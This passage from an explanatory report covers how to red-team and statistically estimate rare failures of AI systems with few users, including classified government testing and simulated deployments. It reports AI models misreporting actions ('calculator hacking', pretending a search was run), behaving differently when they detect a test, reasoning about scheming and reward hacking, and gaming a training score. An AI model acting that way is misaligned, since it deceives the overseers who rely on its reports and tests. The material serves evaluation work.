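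Fixed criteria seem to help. In the clinical reasoning benchmark, an automated grader with a list of criteria agreed with the majority of three physicians (kappa 0.86, accuracy 94.5%) about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Physicians could therefore write the criteria and leave most of the grading to a machine. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) divides the work in a related way, with AI agents attacking medical models and physicians reviewing the failures. However, a red team's most valuable findings may be failures that no existing criteria cover.

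Rare failures are hard to find even with a good grader. If an operator used a grader with a 5.5% error rate to check 60,000 of the advisory model's answers for about three severe failures, it would make 3,300 mistakes. The operator could still use it as a first filter if most of its mistakes were false alarms and an expert rechecked everything it flagged.

### Testing on classified systems

The US government wants to build much of this into its own networks. In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an evaluation system under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing*, the system should be able to test any vendor's AI on unclassified, classified and air-gapped networks. It should also run automated attacks,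 simulate failing communications and let experts review the results.

The agencies also asked for methods of building tests around particular missions, at every classification level up to top secret. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that these tests should break each mission into measurable tasks and be hard for vendors to game. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the harness should compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. This comparison is particularly relevant to advisory systems because it could show whether analysts catch the model's errors or accept them.

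Proposals were due on 24 March, and the agencies do not appear to have announced a winner. If the system works, cleared staff could repeat the same tests after every change of model or supplier.

Government specialists already red-team frontier models in classified settings, mostly to find out whether the models could help someone do serious damage. In April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

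Anthropic later explained how the findings led to a safeguard even though the details were secret. After a year of testing, the NNSA prepared a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations, and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. NNSA staff checked the results, and Anthropic made improvements and repeated the process. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It did less well on real conversations, wrongly flagging some discussions of nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East put them in the news. A military unit could use a similar method to tell a supplier about a failure without sending the secret documents that caused it.

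The government has since expanded its testing. By May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments. It also says developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

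In June an executive order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it leaves no independent expert able to catch mistakes, and recommends using federally funded research centres as outside assessors.

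Outsiders can learn little about these tests. The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

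Publishing the results would help the public more than it would help the operator of a niche system. A model that can't help anyone build a weapon may still give an analyst a confident wrong answer. The version on the analyst's network may also behave differently from one tested without its safeguards.

### Is red-teaming mostly for show?

Some researchers suspect that developers use red-teaming to look responsible. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed scope, structure or standard of assessment, which has raised concerns that exercises done for show are replacing real risk reduction. *Security practices in AI development* (2025), which draws on a 2024 study by Feffer and colleagues, describes how a developer can tailor an exercise to the threats it thinks matter, then cite the exercise whenever anyone raises concerns. If the developer doesn't publish the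 tests, outsiders can't see what the team left out.

Defenders of red-teaming usually argue that it finds kinds of failure nobody had listed. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found it particularly valuable for this. The healthcare workshop offers some support, since its organisers chose their categories only after seeing the findings. But most of those categories, including hallucination, anchoring and sycophancy, were already familiar from earlier research. The clinicians mainly contributed knowledge of where these weaknesses could hurt a patient, which is valuable to a hospital but makes a weaker case for red-teaming than discovering new kinds of failure would.

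An operator can test whether red-teaming finds failures that its own staff didn't expect. Before the exercise, the people responsible for the system list every kind of failure they expect and put the list aside. Afterwards, they count the confirmed findings that don't fit anything on the list. If there are none after several exercises with different experts, the operator might do better to spend the money on checking real outputs.

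Another sign of a useful exercise is that something changes afterwards. The nuclear exercise produced a classifier that government specialists checked, and it later flagged test prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. The military medicine exercise may also have led to improvements, but the Department has published too little for outsiders to tell. An operator with 40 users can avoid this problem without publishing anything. It can give each confirmed finding an owner and a retest date, and let the analysts who found the failures decide whether the fixes work.

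## Estimating the failures that testing has not shown

At the end of a red-team exercise, the operator has a list of confirmed failures and wants to know how much is missing from it. Statisticians have long worked on similar problems. A botanist who has recorded 29 species on an island may want to know the chance that the next plant belongs to a thirtieth, and a hydrologist with 50 years of river levels may have to estimate the worst flood in 500. The statistical methods for these problems also work on failures, but each needs a particular kind of data, and data from systems with few users often violate the methods' assumptions.

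### Kinds of failure seen only once

Suppose that users of the advisory model report 60 failures in a year, most of them mild. Someone sorts the reports into kinds, such as outdated figures, misread tables and invented sources. Five common kinds account for 30 reports, six kinds occur twice each, and 18 kinds occur once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses only the last of these numbers:

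chance that the next report is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all reports = 18/60 = 30%

This works because a report picked at random from the pile can be treated as if it had just arrived. Of the 60 reports, 18 describe a kind of failure that appears in no other report, so each of those 18 would have been new to someone who had read the other 59. Dividing 18 by the year's 10,000 uses gives the chance that the next use ends in a new kind of failure, which is about one in 560, provided that users report every failure.

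In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose using the estimate to guide software releases. Testers would keep testing until the estimate falls below the risk the developer will tolerate. They would not need to work out the operational profile first, because a defect that many users encounter also appears in many reports.

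The "upper bound" in the title holds only on average. In a simulated program with 20 equally common defects, 25 reports gave an average estimate of 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of trials. With 100 reports, that share rose to 89%.

A formula that McAllester and Ortiz published in 2003, and that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates, limits the error for any mixture of kinds. With probability 1 − γ, the estimate from n reports is off by no more than

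1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 60 reports and 95% confidence, the margin is 67 percentage points, so an estimate of 30% shows only that the true value is below 97%. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 2,600 reports. This margin is a worst case, however. Esty's 1983 approximation, which also uses the number of kinds of failure seen twice, gives a range of 14% to 46% for the same example. Even at 14%, about one report in seven will describe a new kind of failure.

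If no kind of failure occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, even if there are few reports. The rule of three is then safer to use, since a particular kind that is absent from 60 reports could still make up 5% of future ones.

Reporting habits in a small office can also distort the estimate. When one of 40 colleagues reports a problem, the others soon hear of it and may not report it again. Most kinds of failure then appear only once in the reports, and the estimate rises towards 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas rule out public defect archives for this reason and recommend recording every encounter automatically. Bursts of related failures can make the estimate too low, as when ten analysts report the same mistake on the same morning. An operator should therefore ask for a report every time a failure occurs, but count such a burst as one report.

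The formula also gives a formatting slip the same weight as a dangerous recommendation. The advisory model fails severely only about once in two years, so severe failures are too rare to provide a sample on their own. The operator has to include mild failures in the estimate and guess how many of the kinds of failure not yet seen will be severe.

Fixing a failure can make the estimate out of date. Suppose the model often refuses to read scanned tables, and after an update fixes this, users may discover that it misreads them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that hidden defects need no separate allowance, because they can't affect more users than the defect that hides them. But when that defect was common and well known, the failures it hid could be common too, and the old reports would not include them. The operator should start a new sample after the fix.

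Testers can also apply the formula to red-team findings, but the result then describes red-teaming rather than ordinary use. If 18 of 60 findings are failures seen only once, the next finding has about a 30% chance of being new, which is a good reason to continue red-teaming.

### Comparing the findings of two teams

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If few fish in the second batch carry marks, the lake must hold many more than the first catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture–recapture, on inspections since 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two teams search the same system separately and then compare their lists:

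estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If team A finds 30 failures, team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24/12 = 60. Team B found 12 of A's 30 failures, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failures in the system, the total is 24/0.4 = 60. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different failures, so by this estimate there are 18 that neither has found.

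With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. The statistician Douglas Chapman's version corrects for small samples by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end. It gives 31 × 25/13 − 1, or about 59 failures, with a 95% range from 42 to 75, so between none and 33 could remain unfound. Mistakes in matching the lists also affect the estimate. If the organisers overlook four of the 12 shared findings because the teams described them differently, the estimated total rises from 60 to 90.

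The formula assumes that team B is no more likely to find a failure that team A found than one that team A missed. This assumption fails when the teams think alike, because the same failures are obvious to both. For example, a system might have 100 failures, of which 20 are obvious and 80 are obscure. If each team finds 90% of the obvious failures and 10% of the obscure ones, each list will have about 26 failures, and about 17 will be on both. The formula gives a total of 26 × 26/17, or about 40. The teams have found 35 between them, so they conclude that about five are left, when the true number is 65.

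Failures that neither team would ever look for have no effect on the estimate at all. In the first example, the model could have another 60 failures that occur only in emergencies. If neither team tries an emergency, their lists stay the same and the estimate stays at 60. (Teams that divide the work between them have the opposite problem: their lists overlap too little, and the estimate is too high.)

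Tests on real inspections found the same bias toward low estimates. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, used documents with known defects that professionals at NASA had inspected in the mid-1990s. The estimates were usually too low, especially with few inspectors, and the paper advises against using the method with fewer than four. With four or five, models that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates and suggests correcting them with a factor based on experience.

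El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more optimistic about pairs, partly because they also judged the method by the decisions it led to. In their simulations, using Chapman's version to decide whether a document needed a second inspection led to better decisions than the usual practice of never doing one. The two results are compatible, because an estimate can be far too low and still show that the work isn't finished. A red team that estimates 18 remaining failures therefore has good reason to continue, but an estimate of zero is only weak evidence that it has found them all.

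Using different kinds of sources may help more than adding similar teams. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from incomplete logs. When Theodoro compared the activity logs with a record of the system's final state, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs analysed. When he used only two activity logs, which had lost records in the same outage, it did so in 10. He also found that the output does not show when the estimate has failed, so someone has to check in advance whether the sources could miss the same things.

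The operator of an AI system that few people use could follow this example by comparing the failures a red team finds with those a reviewer finds by reading real outputs. The operator would first have to remove the failures that only strange prompts can cause, because the reviewer could not have seen them.

An older variant, which Mills proposed in 1972, needs only one team. The organisers plant known errors and assume that the team finds the same share of the real ones. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted errors are much easier to find. Planting a few wrong answers among the advisory model's outputs could still be worthwhile. The earlier calculations assumed that analysts notice half of the real failures, and the share of planted ones they catch would give a rough upper limit on that figure.

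### Forecasting from very small probabilities

Good–Turing and capture–recapture only work if testing has found some failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can work even when it has found none. The method relies on variation in a model's answers to the same query. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, and much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest.

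The method starts by measuring this probability, p, for every query in a test set and converting it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out small probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero. The next step is to take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each one to the share of queries scoring at least as high:

ln(share) = a × score + b

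Extending this line gives a forecast for queries rarer than any in the test set. The forecast for the riskiest of n user queries is the score at which the share equals 1/n, converted back into a probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to study floods, gives reasons to expect the line to be roughly straight for many distributions, though not all.

Suppose someone tests the advisory model on 1,000 real questions. The ten highest scores then run from the riskiest question in 100 to the riskiest in 1,000. Say the line puts p at one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the riskiest in 100 and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in questions. The forecast is therefore 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 questions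 (a year's use) and 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000 (ten years' use). Asking each of the 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly have produced no failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse. They had one model write queries meant to extract dangerous chemical and biological information from several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The average error there was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

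Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. This could work for a niche system whose failures are easy to list in advance, such as a model that chooses one of a few diagnostic codes. The advisory model's failures could be worded in too many ways to list, so its operator would have to generate many answers to each question and judge them all. At 100 answers each for 1,000 questions and five minutes per answer, this would take one person over four years of full-time work. An automated grader would be much faster, but its own mistakes could easily outnumber the rare failures.

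*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers using fewer samples. The researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer to correct for the change. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and sycophancy. It requires the model's weights, which a hospital has if it runs an open model but a customer of a commercial service usually doesn't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the risk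 of extreme use of computing resources, in two frontier models and ten open ones. Its estimates varied substantially with the mix of prompts.

Wording alone can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had one model rephrase each harmful query 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. In one case, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%. Two analysts who ask the advisory model the same thing in different words may therefore face very different risks, so the test set should contain questions as users typed them.

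### When the forecast is too low

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and later ones come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, kept that assumption but tried the forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They selected prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

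They identify two causes of underestimates. The highest scores may rise faster than a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of input that turns up later. Random error doesn't explain the underestimates, since with ten scores it tends to make the forecast too high.

Missing a kind of input in testing is a serious problem for a small system. In the earlier example, the advisory model failed severely only when its sources contradicted each other, as they did in one of every 2,000 uses. A random sample of 1,000 questions has a 61% chance of containing no such case. The line would then describe only ordinary questions and might give the forecast of 0.2% for the year's riskiest question. But about five questions that year would have contradictory sources, each with a 10% chance of a severe failure.

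If common inputs carry little information about rare ones, a better formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the existing formula gives accurate forecasts. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large set that represents deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. However, this can make the model more predictable by making it more dangerous. Without a safeguard, the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%, so their main method uses only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

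In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training with the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for ordinary training against leaks. A 60-fold cut in squared error means the typical error shrank by a factor of about eight. In the other main experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent to do the task better cut it by a factor of 15. The case for the method is therefore stronger in the first experiment.

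Real prompts were harder, and the first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models' replies. A version that changes the model as little as possible left the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. It also improved the forecast on 33 of the 40 sets of prompts that Schwarzer and Niekum had held back from training.

The largest model trained in the study had 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. Training against a score can also teach a model to lower the score without behaving better, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. A check for this covered 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its 8,064 replies, and the trained model in none.

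A single niche operator could rarely use this remedy, because it requires access to the weights and a large collection of inputs that includes the rare kinds. But a supplier with many small customers could train a model once on data from all of them, and each hospital could then make its own forecast from a few hundred cases. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when people need repeated forecasts from small test sets. They tested it only on the kinds of input used in training, however, so it could still miss a problem peculiar to one hospital.

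### Matching the estimator to the data

The choice depends mainly on what the operator has been able to record:

| Data available | Suitable estimator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several dozen failures from real use, with every repeat recorded | Good–Turing | Chance that the next failure is of a new kind |
| Separate lists of failures from searches of the same system, ideally four or more | Capture–recapture | Number of failures that nobody has found, usually too low |
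| Several hundred real questions and a way to measure small failure probabilities | Tail forecast | Failure probability of the riskiest future question |
| Logged inputs without correct answers | Good–Turing applied to kinds of input | Share of future inputs unlike any so far |
| Many checked uses with no failures | Rule of three | Upper limit on the failure rate |

Many niche operators have only logged inputs. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply Good–Turing reasoning to kinds of situation instead of kinds of failure. They estimate the share of real use that falls into situations with fewer past examples than a minimum the operator chooses. In records of 275 hospital admissions, grouped by main diagnosis, about 95% of admissions belonged to groups with fewer than five cases.

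That figure depends heavily on how finely the cases are divided. Pal and colleagues first divided motion-sensor data into 14 activities, then into 78 situations by also accounting for the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and the share with too few examples rose. A model also doesn't necessarily fail in a situation with few examples. For example, it may read a scan correctly even when the diagnosis is new to the hospital.

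The method is still useful for deciding what to test. If the advisory model's operator sorts 1,000 logged questions by topic and finds 40 topics that came up only once, about 4% of future questions, or 400 a year, will be on topics that nobody has asked about yet. Those topics aren't in the logs, but the 40 topics suggest where to look, and experienced analysts can probably name some of the missing ones.

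## Simulating the deployment

An operator who has logged a year of questions can ask a new model those questions before anyone relies on its answers. OpenAI does this on a much larger scale with ChatGPT conversations and calls the method Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts for three GPT-5-series models with their behavior after release.

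### Replaying past conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
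5. After release, grade a sample of real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The method differs from red-teaming mainly in using a random sample. Each kind of request appears about as often as it does in real use, so the share of bad replies is a direct estimate of the failure rate. The method simulates only one reply per conversation because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

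The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about the results of a tool. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading. The main results leave out enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from software that other companies built on OpenAI's models, so they provide little evidence about professional use, which is what most niche systems are for.

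### How accurate the forecasts were

Simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common when the change was large. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of disallowed content that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the existing tests nine times, both little better than chance.

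OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. Many rates barely change between models, so a low error alone doesn't show that simulation helps. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their forecasts with simply assuming that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and a statistical test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66).

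Simulation beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. But the assumption is certain to be wrong by at least that factor in the first group, and nobody knows before release which categories will be in it.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a behavior first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about 3, while the actual forecast was too low by a factor of about 21.

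To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in the failure rate had to come from the simulated environment. The environment did cause most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main reason was a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

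A small operator can run the same check before testing a new model by replaying last month's questions with the model already in use. If the new replies are clearly better or worse than the logged ones, something is wrong with the test setup, such as a missing database or different instructions.

The evidence that simulation finds new kinds of failure is weaker. The single success is calculator hacking, a fairly common failure that, in retrospect, an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed before the release of GPT-5.1. The researchers know of no other new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

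### When there are few logs or none

Simulation needs many conversations to find rare failures. When Williams and colleagues looked for new misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed that their audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times. They calculated that it would then be very likely to catch any new kind with a rate above about one in 35,000. For the advisory model's 10,000 questions, the same calculation gives a rate of one in 500. By the rule of three, a reviewer who read every reply and recognised every failure could lower this to one in 3,300, but the reading would take about five months.

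The operator can find more failures with a small log by replaying each question several times. In the earlier example, about five of the year's 10,000 questions involve contradictory sources, and the model fails severely on a tenth of its attempts at them. The chance of producing at least one of these failures is 41% if the operator replays each question once, and 99.5% if it replays each question ten times.

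That makes 100,000 replies to check. A program could reduce the work by comparing the ten replies to each question and flagging only the questions where they disagree, but this would miss questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Repeating the year's questions also can't reveal failures on questions that nobody asked that year, such as those that come up only in an emergency.

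For popular systems, the limit is the size of the simulation. According to Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. The tail forecasts of Jones and colleagues are another way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in the sample. The advisory model would have a failure this rare about once in 1,000 years, so its operator has more reason to worry about the shortage of logs.

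A completely new system has no logs, but people have usually done the same work before. Analysts may have emailed each other questions, and a hospital has an archive of old scans. Scans are the easier case, because a scanner produces the same image whether a person or a model will read it, whereas people may phrase a question to a colleague quite differently from a question to a machine.

Public conversations are another substitute. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers had contributed in 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

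These averages hide a weakness that matters for specialised systems. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting. WildChat's accuracy was checked only against ChatGPT, a general chatbot much like the ones that produced the data, so there is no good reason to expect it to predict failure rates among intelligence analysts.

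Simulation may be more useful for choosing between suppliers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, the automated red-teaming tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as hallucination. If the second explanation is right, an operator can use either ranking to pick a generally better model but will learn little from it about severe failures.

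### Simulating tools and users

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times during one task, and the results depend on the state of other systems at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to a coding agent. They gave the second model the original record of each task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when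 the
second model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, so by then the judge was essentially guessing. However, the researchers had tuned the simulation against this judge, and a different one might detect other flaws.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler version that Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses to test its customer service agents on simulated conversations before release. A batch of 100 conversations ran in under ten minutes. The tests revealed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading the model's tool requests. Faults like these affect a large share of conversations, so even a small test will find them. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems, and the team had to keep updating it as those systems changed. An operator with 40 users would have no less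 of this work to do.

Longer conversations also need someone to play the user. Testers often use a language model, which tends to be easier to serve than a real person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 customer service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite, gave more of the necessary details at the start and complained less about mistakes.

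Making simulated users more realistic is hard. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, cites research in which assistants scored lower with simulated users trained on real users' messages, and treats this as a sign of greater realism. Zhou and colleagues also found that assistants did worse with such models, but they blame the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. For example, one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. So a lower score for the assistant doesn't prove that the simulated user is realistic.

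The gap can be much larger in medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario, some with help from one of three language models. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. When a language model played the patient instead, a relevant condition was named in 60.7% of cases.

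The simulated patients' results showed no relationship to the real participants' results across scenarios, so the simulation could not show which scenarios people would find hard. An operator also could not correct for its optimism by adjusting every result by the same amount. The mismatch was partly because people left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models date from 2024 and newer ones would probably ask better questions, but a simulated patient who volunteers every symptom wouldn't test whether they do.

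Zhou and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulated users and repeating a smaller set with people. This suits a niche system well. If each of the advisory model's 40 users spent an afternoon on five test tasks, the operator could compare the simulated conversations with 200 real ones from the people who will use the system.

### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It is a problem for every method that relies on invented cases, including most red-teaming.

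Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by showing transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking it to label each one. The standard tests included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, and the model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Many of the mislabelled real conversations came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

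A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for thoughts about who might be checking the work and what they would reward. Such thoughts appeared in 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming and 76% from tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They appeared in 0.12% of transcripts from real use and 0.08% of simulated conversations.

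Such thoughts can change what a model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In the study by Williams and colleagues, an automated monitor rated how much these thoughts influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 51 in the scheming tests, 73 in the reward hacking tests, and below 0.1 in real and simulated conversations.

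Most of the signs that gave the tests away were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". An operator can avoid many of them by using logged questions with their original spelling and formatting, and by giving the model the same instructions and documents as in real use. If there are no logs, analysts can write questions as they would on a working day. The operator can then repeat the researchers' check by showing the model a mixture of real and invented transcripts and asking which came from tests. If the model picks out the invented ones, its good behaviour on them is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. If it can't, a more capable model might, so the operator needs to repeat the check with each new model.

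### Simulating the physical world

Logs are much less useful for testing a system that controls equipment, because its actions change what happens next. If a new controller opens a valve that the old one left shut, the temperatures recorded after that moment no longer apply, and testers need a model of the plant to estimate the new ones.

A plant simulator calculates how temperatures, pressures and flows respond to each action. A digital twin is a simulator of one particular plant that receives that plant's sensor readings, so it stays up to date as pipes clog and pumps wear out. Testers can use either one to simulate a pump failure hundreds of times without endangering anyone, as the testers of Sizewell B did. But a digital twin that matches the plant's readings on ordinary days may still be wrong about an emergency, because few or no emergency readings exist to check it against.

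Random simulation takes about as many runs to produce a rare failure as real use would. Adaptive stress testing finds failures faster by letting an algorithm choose what goes wrong. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and apply it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend.

The algorithm controls the parts of the simulation that are normally random, which here were the pilots' manoeuvres when no warning was active. It receives a reward if the aircraft nearly collide and a penalty that depends on how far apart they stay. It also receives more reward for likely manoeuvres than for unlikely ones, because almost any system fails if enough goes wrong at once, and engineers mainly want to know about failures that could plausibly happen. After many attempts, the algorithm returns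 the most likely route to a failure that it has found.

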